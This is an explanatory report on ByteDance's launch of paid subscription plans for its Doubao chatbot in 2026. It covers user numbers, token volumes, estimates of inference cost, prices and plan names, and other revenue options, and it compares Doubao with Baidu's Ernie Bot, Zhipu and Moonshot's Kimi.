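# ByteDance's paid subscription plans for the Doubao chatbot

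## What ByteDance put on sale, and when

Doubao (豆包, literally "bean bun") is an AI chatbot from ByteDance, the Beijing technology company behind TikTok and its sister app in mainland China, Douyin. It is the most widely used chatbot in China and had no paid plans for almost three years. On 24 June 2026 ByteDance began selling three subscriptions to a more capable version, at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month, while keeping the free version.

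### A free chatbot with 345 million users

ByteDance released Doubao in August 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two chatbots do much the same things. Doubao can answer questions, run searches and generate images and video, according to Fortune. ByteDance also sells other companies access to its AI models through its cloud business, Volcano Engine.

The research firm Sacra, in *Doubao Leveraged Douyin to Win*, attributes the chatbot's rise largely to its place inside the short-video app Douyin, where existing users came across it without looking for it. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one firm. ByteDance also spent heavily on publicity. For the Chinese New Year holiday in February 2026, it became the exclusive partner of the Spring Festival Gala, the country's most watched television programme, and Doubao's daily users reached 145 million, according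 to Lv (2026), in *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China's Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*.

The tracking firm QuestMobile estimated that 345 million people opened Doubao at least once in March 2026, about 100 million more than at the start of the year. That was more than its two nearest rivals combined, since Alibaba's chatbot Qwen had 166 million monthly users and DeepSeek had 127 million, according to The Straits Times in *TikTok parent ByteDance plans tiered subscriptions for AI chatbot Doubao*. By June, QuestMobile's estimate for Doubao had risen to 382.3 million, as Caixin reported in *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026).

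In the monthly figures, someone who asks one question in March counts the same as someone who works with the chatbot all day. QuestMobile's daily figure for the first quarter was about 140 million, according to *豆包专业版正式收费，连续包月最高500元* in 证券时报 (the *Securities Times*), so roughly four in ten of the month's users used Doubao on a typical day. Tracking firms also report different totals. Aicpb.com, a rival of QuestMobile, gave Doubao 330 million users and Qwen 233.7 million in May, while QuestMobile gave Qwen only 167.2 million a month later. A gap that wide probably comes from different ways of counting, so a rise or fall is meaningful only within one firm's figures.

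### Tokens, inference and freemium

A language model handles text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. It first processes the tokens in a user's request, then produces the reply one token at a time, and every token takes computation. Engineers call this process inference, to distinguish it from training, the earlier work of building the model. A short factual answer may need a few hundred tokens, while a slide presentation can need many times more because the model has to plan, look things up, write and revise.

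Cheng (2026) reported in *Doubao explores paid tiers in pursuit of AI profitability* that Volcano Engine counted more than 120 trillion tokens a day for the Doubao models in March 2026, twice as many as three months earlier. The count had roughly quadrupled from a little over 30 trillion the previous September, and by June it had passed 180 trillion. The chatbot's monthly users a little more than doubled between August and March, from 157 million to 345 million.

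The token count covers the models wherever they run, including at Volcano Engine's business customers, 140 of which had each used more than a trillion tokens in total by the spring. Dividing it by the number of Doubao users therefore doesn't show that each person was using the chatbot twice as heavily. Use per person surely rose somewhat, since people were turning to video generation and to agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own.

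Lv points out that older internet companies spent almost nothing to serve each additional user and could cover the cost of all their users with advertising. A free chatbot is a more awkward business because inference uses computing power on every request, so costs rise as more people use it.

ByteDance chose a freemium model, in which everyone can use a basic version for free and a minority pays for more. Paid chatbot plans usually offer better models and a larger allowance, which is the amount of computing-heavy use a plan includes before the user must wait, upgrade or pay extra. The company hopes subscribers will pay enough to cover their own costs and some of the costs of free users.

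ChatGPT and its main American rivals already sold subscriptions. In China most of the large chatbots were free, but the search company Baidu introduced a membership for its Ernie Bot at 49.9 yuan in 2023 and dropped it in 2025, and Kimi, a chatbot from the start-up Moonshot AI, has plans from 49 to 699 yuan a month, as Global Times noted in *ByteDance launches paid Doubao Pro plans with AI agent capabilities*. AFP therefore overstated the case in *Bytedance lance un abonnement payant à son chatbot IA* when it called Doubao the first major domestic chatbot to offer a paid subscription. However, no Chinese company had offered one to an audience as large as Doubao's.

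### From the May notice to Doubao Work

The public learned of ByteDance's plan from a notice on Doubao's page in Apple's App Store on Monday 4 May 2026. According to the notice, ByteDance would add paid versions with extra services for professional users alongside the free one. The notice listed names and prices for three plans, but nobody could buy them yet because the paid features were not in the app, as Cheng pointed out in *ByteDance explores AI monetization for Doubao with paid subscription tiers*. As the subject climbed to the top of the trending list on the social network Weibo, ByteDance told Global Times that Doubao would continue to provide free services. The company said it was exploring additional services and still testing the details, which it would publish through official channels at launch.

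On 3 June ByteDance confirmed on Doubao's official WeChat account that it would launch a "professional edition" for work such as software development, data analysis and design, according to Lv in *ByteDance's AI App Doubao to Launch Paid Professional Version*. By 10 June it was testing the subscriptions with a limited group of users. The professional edition went on sale on 24 June, one day after Volcano Engine presented Doubao 2.1 Pro, the model behind it. On 25 August ByteDance launched Doubao Work, a separate product for office tasks.

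The launch came seven weeks after the notice, at least partly for practical reasons. People with knowledge of the plan told the technology news site 36Kr that the desktop and mobile apps needed about a month of adaptation to handle the new functions and payments, according to *豆包回应“付费”传闻,计划推出专业版* (2026), which relayed the report on the portal 新浪网 (Sina).

### The prices

| Plan at launch | Name in the May notice | Per month (yuan) | Per year (yuan) | Twelve monthly payments (yuan) |
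|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 68 | 688 | 816 |
| Enhanced | Enhanced | 200 | 2,048 | 2,400 |
| Premium | Professional | 500 | 5,088 | 6,000 |

The monthly prices are for subscriptions that renew automatically until the user cancels. Paying for a year at once saves about 15 per cent on every plan.

ByteDance did not change these prices between the notice and the launch. On 24 June, *豆包付费版来了！标准套餐连续包月68元，最高每年5088元* (2026), from the Chongqing news portal 华龙网, listed the same three monthly prices and the same 5,088 yuan a year for the top plan. The closest evidence for the two cheaper annual subscriptions comes from the limited test two weeks earlier, when *豆包专业版开启灰度测试，高级版年费5088元* (杨, 2026) listed them at 688 and 2,048 yuan, the same as in May.

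### Why the names and dollar figures differ

The plan names changed between May and June. In the May notice, "professional" (专业版) was the most expensive of the three plans. In the 3 June statement, it had become the name of the whole paid product, and by the 10 June test the 500-yuan plan had been renamed "premium" (高级). A reader who saw "professional, 500 yuan" in May and "professional edition, from 68 yuan" in June could easily mistake the renaming for a large price cut.

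English translations add to the confusion. Several May reports called the 200-yuan plan "advanced", which is also a fair translation of the new Chinese name for the 500-yuan plan. Jiemian's launch report, *ByteDance launches paid Doubao Pro plans with AI agent capabilities*, called the professional edition "Doubao Pro", which is easy to confuse with Doubao 2.1 Pro, the model that powers the product customers subscribe to.

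Press reports convert 68 yuan to between $9.40 and $10 because they use different exchange rates. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, gave the three monthly prices as $9.40, $27.60 and $69, or about 7.24 yuan to the dollar. Cheng's report on the subscription tiers gave $10, $29.30 and $73.30 for the same notice, or about 6.82 yuan to the dollar. At that rate, 68 yuan is $9.97, which rounds to $10.

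The lower figure probably rests on an out-of-date exchange rate. Other conversions from May put the dollar at around 6.8 yuan, and Lv's articles used about 6.8 in June and 6.7 in August. Some outlets used both the old and new rates. Yicai (2026), a business news service, gave the range of plans as $9.50 to $73, converting the lowest price at one rate and the highest at another. Global Times wrote $9.4 in May and $10 in June, which looks like a 6 per cent price rise although the price in yuan had not changed. The Straits Times, a Singapore paper, listed the plans at $13, $37 and $93 in Singapore dollars. Giving prices in yuan avoids these problems, but as a rough estimate, $10 a month is closer than $9.40.

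### The decisions behind the plans

A company that wants to charge for a free chatbot has to make many decisions before it can publish a price list, and more afterwards. Their order matters because most of them depend on earlier ones.

1. Estimate what the service costs to run, and how far a quick answer differs in cost from a long piece of office work.
2. Choose where the income should come from. Subscriptions are one possibility; advertising, shopping and sales to businesses are others.
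3. Decide which features stay free. Doubao's rivals were free and a download away, so a line in the wrong place could cost it users.
4. Set the prices, and the allowance that each plan includes.
5. Tell users. In Doubao's case they knew the prices seven weeks before they could buy anything.
6. Change the plans once people have started to use them. ByteDance launched Doubao Work only two months after the first subscriptions went on sale.
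7. Judge whether charging works, which takes figures that download charts do not supply, above all the conversion rate: the share of active users who pay.

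## Estimating what Doubao costs to run

ByteDance has not said what Doubao costs to run, so outsiders have to estimate it from token counts and price lists, which can be very misleading. Public estimates range from about 20 million to 720 million yuan a day, mostly because analysts converted tokens into money in different ways.

### Why a reply costs more than a video view

When someone opens a clip on Douyin, the server sends a copy of an existing file. A chatbot usually has to compute a new answer for each request, even when two people ask nearly the same question.

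In *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%*, a report for the Chinese business outlet LatePost, 高 and 陈 (2026) wrote that running Doubao cost more than the total operating costs of the video site Bilibili, although Doubao's users together spent less than an eighth as much time in the app as Bilibili's users did.

Long conversations cost more per reply than short ones. A language model refers to the preceding text each time it produces a token, which takes memory and fast links between chips. In *“AI免费”退场？* (董, 2026), an AI practitioner says that each extra use of a language model costs the same as the last, and even more as the text grows longer.

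Twice as many users asking the same things need roughly twice the computing, or somewhat less if busy servers can process more requests together. The consultant Li Chengdong overstated this growth when he said that computing costs "rise exponentially with user scale", in AFP's *ByteDance rolls out paid subscriptions for China's largest AI chatbot* (2026).

Office work multiplies the cost, partly because a model making slides rereads its earlier work at most steps. In data analysis, the model similarly writes code, runs it and corrects its mistakes in a loop. 董 reported that Zhang Peng, the head of the rival developer Zhipu, has said a complex task can take tens of times, or even a hundred times, as many tokens as a simple question. HK01's *120萬億Token！中國AI正在「卷」死美國*, an excitable column but useful for orders of magnitude, put a business task done by an agent at hundreds of thousands of tokens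 and sometimes more than a million. It put one minute of 720p video at over a million tokens, more than 100 times an ordinary text chat.

Token counts probably overstate the cost of video. 高 and 陈 write that video models process data in large batches and put less strain on the links between chips than language models do. A video token and a text token therefore take different amounts of work. In October 2026 Doubao's head of public relations, Liu Xing, said that only about 10 per cent of ByteDance's computing power went into training and running video-generation models. Lianhe Zaobao's *豆包发言人指“一半算力用于视频和短剧”不实* (2026) noted that Liu did not say what the other 90 per cent was for.

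The cost also depends on the model. Cheng Yu of China Daily reports that Tan Dai, who runs Volcano Engine, has said more advanced models cost more per token. A demanding office task therefore tends to use more tokens, and more expensive ones.

### 180 trillion tokens a day

李 (2026) reports in *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro* that the June total, which Tan announced on 23 June 2026, was 1,500 times the May 2024 figure of 120 billion tokens a day.

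Tan also said that growth showed no sign of slowing, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). This is true in absolute terms, as daily usage rose by about 60 trillion tokens in both the three months to March and the three months to June, but the growth rate halved from 100 per cent to 50 per cent. The absolute increase is the more useful measure for someone who has to buy servers.

ByteDance does not appear to have announced a higher total since. In August, Beijing Youth Daily's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing in H1* (2026) still gave the figure as more than 180 trillion.

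### Turning tokens into yuan

Most public estimates multiply the token total by a price from Volcano Engine's list, usually that of the older model Doubao 1.6. Business customers pay 0.8 yuan per million input tokens (text the model reads) and 8 yuan per million output tokens (text it writes) for requests with up to about 32,000 input tokens.

If all 120 trillion daily tokens in March were input, they would come to 96 million yuan a day at 0.8 yuan per million tokens. Beijing Daily's *豆包拟推付费订阅服务 大模型将告别免费时代？* (2026) used these prices to suggest that text alone might cost up to tens of millions of yuan a day.

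Some of the tokens must be output, however. If one in ten is, the sum becomes:

- 108 million × 0.8 yuan = 86.4 million yuan for input
- 12 million × 8 yuan = 96 million yuan for output
- total: about 182 million yuan a day

The assumption that one token in ten is output is a guess, and the result is sensitive to it. If one token in five were output, the bill would be about 269 million yuan.

The estimate is even more sensitive to the choice of model. 經濟通通訊社's *【ＡＩ】字節發布豆包大模型2.0，推理能力達世界頂尖水平* gave the February prices of Doubao 2.0 Pro, and 证券时报 gave those of 2.1 Pro, the model behind the professional edition. The table applies each price to the same 120 trillion tokens.

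| Model | Input, yuan per million tokens | Output, yuan per million tokens | Daily bill if all tokens are input (million yuan) | Daily bill if one in ten is output (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.6 | 0.8 | 8 | 96 | 182 |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | 3.2 | 16 | 384 | 538 |
| Doubao 2.1 Pro | 6 | 30 | 720 | 1,008 |

The last figure, roughly a billion yuan a day, would come to about 368 billion yuan a year. That is far more than the 200 billion yuan ByteDance reportedly planned to invest in AI infrastructure in 2026, so the real cost of running Doubao must be much lower.

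The price list is more useful for comparing single tasks. Volcano Engine would charge less than half a fen (a fen is a hundredth of a yuan) for a quick answer on Doubao 1.6 with 500 tokens of input and 500 of output. It would charge 4.20 yuan, nearly a thousand times as much, for an agent task on Doubao 2.1 Pro that used 500,000 tokens, a tenth of them output. Caching, which lets a model reuse stored results for text it has already processed, lowers the price of input from 6 yuan per million tokens to 1.2. With all its input cached, the charge for the agent task would fall to about 2 yuan.

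### The published estimates

Huxiu's *字节开始跟你算账了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, contains two estimates that differ by a factor of three or more. The article attributes the lower one, 130 million to 240 million yuan a day, to the brokerages Guolian Securities and Minsheng Securities, though it is often credited to Huxiu. The brokerages assumed the cheapest model. Spread over 180 trillion tokens, their estimate comes to 0.72 to 1.33 yuan per million tokens, which is so close to the Doubao 1.6 price list that they probably did much the same calculation as the one above.

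The higher estimate, 720 million yuan a day, came from a cost breakdown circulating on the programmers' site CSDN. It multiplies 180 trillion tokens a day by 4 yuan per million tokens. The breakdown attributes 58 per cent of the cost of a request to hardware depreciation and 29 per cent to electricity, while HK01 put electricity at 60 to 80 per cent of a model's operating costs. Neither figure for electricity is very reliable, given how far apart they are.

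高 and 陈 based their estimate on Volcano Engine's prices, the profit margin on the Doubao models and the habits of Doubao's users. They concluded that the app used up "tens of millions" of yuan a day in May. They also wrote that ByteDance's video model, Seedance, brought in more than 1 billion yuan a month, roughly enough to offset Doubao's computing costs. That would put those costs at something like 33 million yuan a day, or 12 billion a year. Tan has since called all the circulating figures for Seedance's revenue wrong and too high, according to *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (摩根商研所, 2026), but that objection is to the revenue figures rather than the estimate of Doubao's daily spending.

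The analytics firm Xsignal gave a lower estimate of Doubao's inference cost, about 8 billion yuan a year, or 22 million a day, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸AI應用收錢難 豆包推出付費版流失600萬用戶*. Xsignal listed chips separately, at tens of billions of yuan a year, so the 8 billion probably leaves out much of the cost of computing.

### Why the larger sums are too high

The larger estimates count every token that any Doubao model handles as chatbot use, which a rough check shows is far too many. 高 and 陈 wrote that more than 200 million people used the app each day. If those people had been responsible for all 120 trillion tokens processed daily in March, each would have used about 600,000 a day, equivalent to sixty or more text chats by HK01's figure for tokens per chat. But the average monthly user spent only 143.7 minutes in the app in June, or less than five minutes a day, according to QuestMobile figures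 in TMTPost's *豆包收费背后* (2026).

Business customers account for some of the rest. 世界新聞網's *AI推理需求爆發 中企搶建Token工廠 火山引擎市占奪冠* reported that the research firm IDC counted 1,944 trillion tokens on China's public clouds in all of 2025, of which Volcano Engine handled 49.5 per cent. Volcano Engine's share averages about 2.6 trillion a day, while the Doubao models had passed 30 trillion a day by September. Customers' use surely grew during the year, and IDC may not count tokens as ByteDance does. Even so, most of the total seems to come from inside ByteDance, from Doubao and the company's other apps and tools. ByteDance has not published the split.

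A list price also normally overstates the cost because it includes a profit margin. Seedance has a gross margin of 70 per cent, according to 高 and 陈, so servers and inference take about 3 yuan of every 10 that customers pay. If the language models had the same margin, which nobody outside ByteDance can confirm, the estimate of 182 million yuan above would fall to about 55 million.

Large customers may not pay the list price either. IDC forecast that China's whole market for model services would process 40,000 trillion tokens in 2026 and bring in 18.6 billion yuan, or less than 0.47 yuan per million tokens. CnTechPost's *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up* (2026) reports that Volcano Engine's target for the year was a little over 10 billion yuan before the company raised it. Billing all 120 trillion tokens a day at 0.8 yuan per million would have brought in 35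 billion yuan over a year.

Prices can also rise for reasons unrelated to the work a chip does. A government research institute found that the average price of Chinese model services, adjusted for different billing methods, nearly doubled from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025 to 13.46 yuan in 2026. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* took this as a sign of strong demand. Chips and memory had also become more expensive, so costs explain part of the rise, but an estimate based on list prices cannot separate the effects of cost and demand.

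Even ByteDance's accountants have to use judgement in working out the running cost, because the company mostly owns its data centres and chips and spreads their price over the years it expects to use them. A chip written off over three years costs twice as much per year as the same chip written off over six. 高 and 陈 point out that the industry has not agreed on the right period, since AI chips go out of date so quickly.

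The most believable public estimate for Doubao itself in spring 2026 is therefore tens of millions of yuan a day, probably towards the lower end. The estimate is still uncertain, because LatePost assumed that each daily user spent 15 to 20 minutes in the app, which looks high against QuestMobile's data, and left out the data centres that ByteDance built for training.

If Doubao costs 33 million yuan a day to run, the average daily user costs about 17 fen a day, or 5 yuan a month. 高 and 陈 estimate that a day's text chat costs only a few fen per person, which would come to perhaps 6 million to 10 million yuan for 200 million people. By their figures, most of the cost comes from step-by-step reasoning, image recognition, and voice and video calls, which cost several times to dozens of times as much as plain chat. A company in ByteDance's position would therefore want its costs broken down by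 feature before making any decision about charging.

### Investment plans and the fall in profit

Reports about Doubao's costs often mention ByteDance's investment budget, which covers more than running the chatbot. The budget pays for chips and buildings that will last for years and are also used to train models, run other apps and serve business customers. If ByteDance spent 200 billion yuan and wrote it off over five years, the annual cost would be 40 billion yuan, and Doubao would account for only part of that.

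The South China Morning Post reported on 9 May that ByteDance had raised its AI infrastructure budget from 160 billion yuan to 200 billion, according to Cheng Zi in *Doubao prepares paid subscriptions as ByteDance seeks AI returns*. On 27 May Bloomberg reported that the company was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion, or about 475 billion yuan. That is more than twice the earlier figure, but it was an upper limit still under consideration, and ByteDance had published neither number. Zheshang Securities estimated total capital spending for 2025 at about 160 billion yuan, including 90 billion for AI computing power, according to 董.

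Plans on this scale depend on lenders and chip supply. According to 聯合新聞網's *字節跳動：陸本土AI晶片將為大規模訓練提供支撐*, Bloomberg reported in early December 2026 that banks were reassessing a $1.2 billion loan after new American limits on chip exports. The loan was for what was to be ByteDance's largest data centre outside China.

Several outlets reported that ByteDance's net profit fell by more than 70 per cent in 2025, and some tied the fall directly to Doubao. 聯合新聞網 cited people with knowledge of the matter who blamed heavy spending on AI in the second half of the year. But Cheng Zi reported that ByteDance attributed the decline mainly to the accounting rules it uses, the international financial reporting standards (IFRS).

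Accounting rules can have an effect of this size. Under IFRS, for example, companies often record preferred shares held by investors as a debt. When a company's valuation rises, the debt grows and the company books a loss, although no cash has left it. The reported explanation doesn't make clear whether this happened at ByteDance.

Another reason to be careful with the 70 per cent figure is that it conflicts with another report of ByteDance's profit. 高 and 陈 wrote that 200 billion yuan was about 60 per cent of the company's 2025 profit, which puts that profit at around 330 billion. If profit had fallen 70 per cent to reach that level, it would have been over 1.1 trillion yuan in 2024, which is not credible. The two reports must be using different measures of profit. On LatePost's measure, a Doubao bill of 12 billion yuan a year would be under 4 per cent of profit, too little to explain a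 large fall in profit.

### Whether costs forced ByteDance to charge

Most commentators assumed that costs drove ByteDance to introduce the paid plans. Cheng Yu wrote that a surge in computing costs was behind the idea. 摩根商研所 claimed that ByteDance could no longer afford the expense, and Huxiu called the pressure unavoidable. Zhang Yi of the research firm iiMedia told Beijing Daily that Doubao had nearly run out of new users to win and that charging would spread the cost of its most demanding tasks.

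ByteDance denied to the business magazine Caixin that costs had forced it to charge, according to TMTPost. People close to the company said its models had become good enough for complex, valuable work, which takes more computing power and time, and that the paid service was meant to meet demand for such work.

That explanation is partly about cost, but it is compatible with the denial if the cost of the existing free service is separated from the cost of new features. ByteDance could probably have kept paying for ordinary chat, at a few fen per person per day. Agent tasks cost several yuan each, so offering them without limit to 345 million people would have been much harder to afford. If just 1% of those people had run one 4.20-yuan task a day, the bill at list prices would have been about 14 million yuan a day, nearly half of LatePost's estimate for the whole app.

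ByteDance's financial decisions support this reading. It was increasing its investment in AI when it introduced the plans, and a source told 36Kr that ByteDance would not judge Doubao in 2026 by the share of users who paid. A company desperate to recover its costs would be unlikely to waive that target. However, Cheng Zi relayed 36Kr's report that ByteDance cut its spending on promoting Doubao at the start of 2026 because inference was so expensive. This is slightly at odds with the Spring Festival Gala campaign that February, but it suggests that managers were monitoring inference costs well before the May notice.

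高 and 陈 reported that Doubao would use even more computing if ByteDance could get more Nvidia chips and if Chinese factories could make more chips for inference. They also reported that in the spring ByteDance began moving AI resources from mass-market products such as Doubao towards products for businesses. A chip generating slides for a free user cannot serve a paying company at the same time, so the free service costs ByteDance some sales as well as electricity and hardware.

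## Choosing between subscriptions and other income

A chatbot like Doubao could earn money from its users, advertisers, merchants selling to those users, and businesses that want access to the same models. ByteDance has tried all four. By May 2026, when it announced the subscription plans, business customers were already paying a lot for the models behind Doubao, but the chatbot itself earned very little.

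### Charging users

With subscriptions, the users who request expensive tasks pay for them. Subscriptions also give ByteDance no reason to bias Doubao's answers, because the company earns the same 68 yuan whichever washing machine the chatbot recommends.

One difficulty with subscriptions is that the fee is fixed while the cost of serving a subscriber varies. At Volcano Engine's list prices, 68 yuan would pay for about sixteen agent tasks at 4.20 yuan each, which a busy office worker could run in a week. Cheng Zi recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2025 that the company was losing money on ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan. Light users, meanwhile, have little reason to subscribe. Cheng Zi points out that a free chatbot is good enough for their everyday questions, and that no company wants to withdraw its free version while rivals offer something similar.

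Chinese consumers pay for digital services, but usually not much. Tencent Video had 365 million monthly users in July 2025, of whom 110 million, or about 30 per cent, were paying members, according to TMTPost. At the video service Mango TV, membership grew by 3.1 per cent in 2025 to 75.6 million, but income from members fell by 9.8 per cent to 4.65 billion yuan, or about 5 yuan per member per month. Tencent's music apps earn an average of 12 yuan a month from each paying user, less than a fifth of the price of Doubao's cheapest plan.

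However, what people pay for entertainment may be a poor guide to what they will pay for a work tool. An online seller who had subscribed to the 200-yuan plan told TMTPost that she estimated it added at least 2,000 yuan a month to her income. A chemistry teacher on the 68-yuan plan said that even this price hurt. Two examples are weak evidence, but the people most likely to subscribe to Doubao are probably those who can quantify the work it saves them.

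### Selling advertisements

Advertising pays for Douyin, and ByteDance already has advertisers and a system, Ocean Engine, for selling them ads. Advertising also earns money from users who will never subscribe.

A chatbot has less room for advertising than a video app. Douyin can place an advertisement between two videos, where users can easily flick past it. Doubao users are reading a single answer, so an advertisement either gets in the way or looks like part of the advice. Many visits are also short. The average user opened Doubao 76.7 times in June 2026, and 40.6 per cent of visits lasted less than three minutes, according to QuestMobile data reported by TMTPost.

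If Doubao costs 33 million yuan a day to run, or 990 million a month, advertising would have to bring in roughly 3.4 fen per visit to cover it. This assumes about 29 billion visits a month, based on June's 382.3 million users making 76.7 visits each. Advertisers would have to pay 34 yuan per thousand advertisements if every visit included one, or 340 yuan per thousand if only one visit in ten did. Many visits would be hard to sell, since a homework question, for example, gives little indication of what the user might buy.

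ByteDance ran a small test of direct advertising in Doubao around October 2025. It suspended a wider launch because of problems with the user experience, according to an unnamed source quoted by 36Kr and cited by Cheng Zi. The account gives no figures, so it isn't clear whether people used Doubao less, complained or ignored the advertisements. Doubao now answers the question and then adds a row of product recommendations.

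OpenAI went ahead with advertising a few months later. In January 2026 it expanded ChatGPT Go, a cheap plan launched in India the previous August, to the rest of the world. The plan costs $8 a month in the United States, against $20 for ChatGPT Plus, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide*. TMTPost reports that Go came with the first advertisements in ChatGPT, while Cheng Zi dates the first tests to February. OpenAI earns money from both users and advertisers through Go, so a company doesn't have to choose between the two.

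ByteDance's AI models also bring in advertising money that doesn't depend on showing ads in Doubao. Cheap video generation has drawn many new companies into making short dramas, and they find viewers mainly by buying promotion on Douyin. Cheng Zi reports that someone in the trade told 36Kr that spending to promote AI-made short dramas through Ocean Engine was peaking at about 120 million yuan a day. Some of that money would probably have gone into promoting conventionally filmed dramas anyway, so only part of it is a gain from AI.

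### Taking a cut of shopping

Doubao has recommended products from Douyin's online store since October 2025. A user who asks for a good rice cooker gets an answer with product links, and ByteDance earns a commission if the user buys one. In March 2026 ByteDance added ordering and payment inside the Doubao app, so buyers no longer had to switch to Douyin. TMTPost describes this as a formal launch, while Cheng Zi cites a Jiemian report from the same month that ByteDance was still testing the feature internally.

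Shopping has an advantage over ordinary advertising because a person who has just asked what to buy probably welcomes a suggestion. ByteDance also owns the store, Douyin. OpenAI introduced a similar feature, Instant Checkout, in September 2025 and cancelled it in March 2026. Cheng Zi argues that Doubao and Qwen have a better chance because Douyin and Taobao, Alibaba's store, already have the products, merchants, payment systems and delivery. Alibaba connected Qwen to Taobao on 11 May 2026.

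Doubao earns little so far. LatePost estimated in May that it made less than 1 million yuan a day, which TMTPost attributes mainly to commission from Douyin's store. That is under half a fen for each of its 200 million daily users, who cost about 17 fen each. Subscriptions could easily bring in more. If 441,000 people, or 0.13 per cent of Doubao's monthly users in March, took the 68-yuan plan, they would pay 30 million yuan a month, before payment fees and the cost of serving them.

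36Kr's source gave a more encouraging figure, a conversion rate of more than 3 per cent. This is the share of people who tapped a product card and then viewed the product's page to the end. It doesn't measure Doubao's sales, because some people may buy without viewing the whole page and others view it all and leave without buying. The source also said that users had been more receptive to AI recommendations since April than in late 2025.

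Doubao's income is low partly because ByteDance limits product recommendations. According to TMTPost, Doubao recommends products when a user clearly wants to buy something, but not when the user only wants information or a plan. ByteDance could earn more by showing products more often, but it would risk the same trouble it had with advertising.

Merchants can also damage trust. Some already practise "generative engine optimisation", shaping web content so that AI models rank their products higher. Cheng Zi doubts whether consumers will still treat recommendations as objective advice once commercial interests influence those recommendations.

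Getting people into the habit of shopping through a chatbot may also be expensive. Alibaba spent 3 billion yuan during the New Year holiday encouraging people to order milk tea through Qwen, and it remains unclear whether they kept using it. Alibaba expects such everyday services to meet only 10 to 20 per cent of users' needs, TMTPost reports.

ByteDance planned to subsidise purchases in the third quarter of 2026 and begin normal operation in the fourth, and did not expect returns until 2027 at the earliest. In June it also began testing taxi bookings through Doubao in Beijing and Hangzhou.

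### Selling models to businesses

Business customers usually pay by the token, so they pay more when they use more computing. This avoids the main weakness of a fixed monthly fee. A company also has a clear reason to pay if a model saves its staff time. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had more than 300,000 business customers in October 2025, and they brought in about 80 per cent of its revenue, according to Cheng Zi.

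Volcano Engine leads this business in China. According to IDC, it had 49.5 per cent of model use on Chinese public clouds in 2025, in a market that had grown 16-fold in a year. Public clouds rent computing to many customers, so the figure excludes companies that run models on their own machines. It also measures tokens rather than revenue, and a provider with low prices can process half the tokens while earning much less than half the revenue.

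The amounts are still far larger than Doubao's income. Volcano Engine's original target for model services in 2026, a little over 10 billion yuan, is about 27 million yuan a day. ByteDance said at the end of 2025 that this business was growing faster than it had expected, according to TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao reaches 100M DAU with minimal marketing spend* (2025). The target is close to the 33 million yuan a day that Doubao may cost, but Volcano Engine has to cover its own computing costs from that revenue before it can help pay for the chatbot's.

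Competition could also push prices down. Alibaba's rival service, Model Studio, had eight times as many customers in early 2026 as a year earlier. Income from businesses also does not limit how much computing free users request, whereas a subscription charges for the most demanding tasks.

ByteDance may eventually sell Doubao to companies too. TMTPost, citing 36Kr, reported that ByteDance was planning an enterprise edition that would connect to a customer's internal systems.

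### Why Baidu gave up charging

Baidu was the first large Chinese company to try subscriptions. In November 2023 it began selling a professional version of Ernie Bot for 59.9 yuan a month, or 49.9 yuan with automatic renewal. Subscribers got its newest model, Ernie 4.0, and better image generation, while everyone else could use the older Ernie 3.5 for free.

Few people paid for Ernie Bot. By May 2024 it had earned less than $500,000 from subscriptions and other in-app purchases, according to an estimate by the tracking firm Sensor Tower cited in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race* (Zhang, 2024). At 49.9 yuan each, $500,000 is about 72,000 monthly payments, or some 11,000 subscribers at any one time. The true number was probably higher, since Sensor Tower's research left out Android app stores, and most Chinese phones run Android. Even ten times as many subscribers would have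 been only about 0.05 per cent of the 200 million users Baidu reported that April.

Baidu had little reason to compete for income from subscriptions and purchases. It expected Ernie to add several billion yuan to its advertising and cloud income in 2024, hundreds of times what Sensor Tower could find from those sources.

In May 2024, Baidu's Ernie Bot was the only one of China's five leading chatbots with a paid plan. Baidu made it free in March 2025, sooner than planned, and removed the option to pay in April. The Straits Times attributes the change to the spread of free rivals such as DeepSeek. A year later, the chatbot was not among China's ten most popular AI apps. Dropping the charge evidently didn't win users back, so the price was probably only one of Ernie Bot's problems.

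### Zhipu's small income and Kimi's shortage of chips

Zhipu began selling memberships for its chatbot, Qingyan, in September 2024, from 19 yuan a month. They included video generation, video calls and AI painting. That December, the company reported annual recurring revenue of more than 10 million yuan, according to TMTPost. Annual recurring revenue is current subscription income expressed as a yearly rate, so Zhipu had not yet received that much. About 44,000 people on the cheapest membership would bring in 10 million yuan a year, but Zhipu has not said how many subscribers it had.

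Moonshot AI began charging for its Kimi chatbot in 2024 with one-off payments. Users could buy priority at busy times for 5.2 yuan for four days, up to 399 yuan for a year (Le, *Moonshot AI's Kimi Chatbot, China's answer to ChatGPT, offers premium service*). Moonshot AI replaced these payments with monthly memberships in September 2025.

By mid-June 2026 Kimi's annual recurring revenue had passed $300 million, but more than 70 per cent of it came from developers who connect their own software to Kimi's models, so the total doesn't prove that Chinese consumers will pay for a chatbot. The rest, at most about $90 million a year or 1.7 million yuan a day, came from consumer subscriptions and services for companies. If half of that came from consumers, Kimi was earning nearly as much from its subscribers as Doubao did from shopping, even though Kimi had far fewer users.

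Moonshot has since found another way to charge businesses. Anyone can download and run its model Kimi K3, but a cloud company with annual revenue above $20 million needs a separate agreement to resell the model as a service. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope*, expect Moonshot to take a share of the revenue from these deals.

K3 also attracted more users than Moonshot could serve. The company presented the model in mid-July 2026 and stopped selling consumer subscriptions to new customers on 19 July. In a statement reprinted in full in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅* (杨, 2026), it said that requests over the previous 48 hours had come close to the limit of its servers. Moonshot reserved its computing power for existing subscribers. They could still renew and would be able to upgrade, but the company could not say when new plans would go on sale, according to Kimi's *Notice on Membership Subscription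 Plan Adjustments* (2026).

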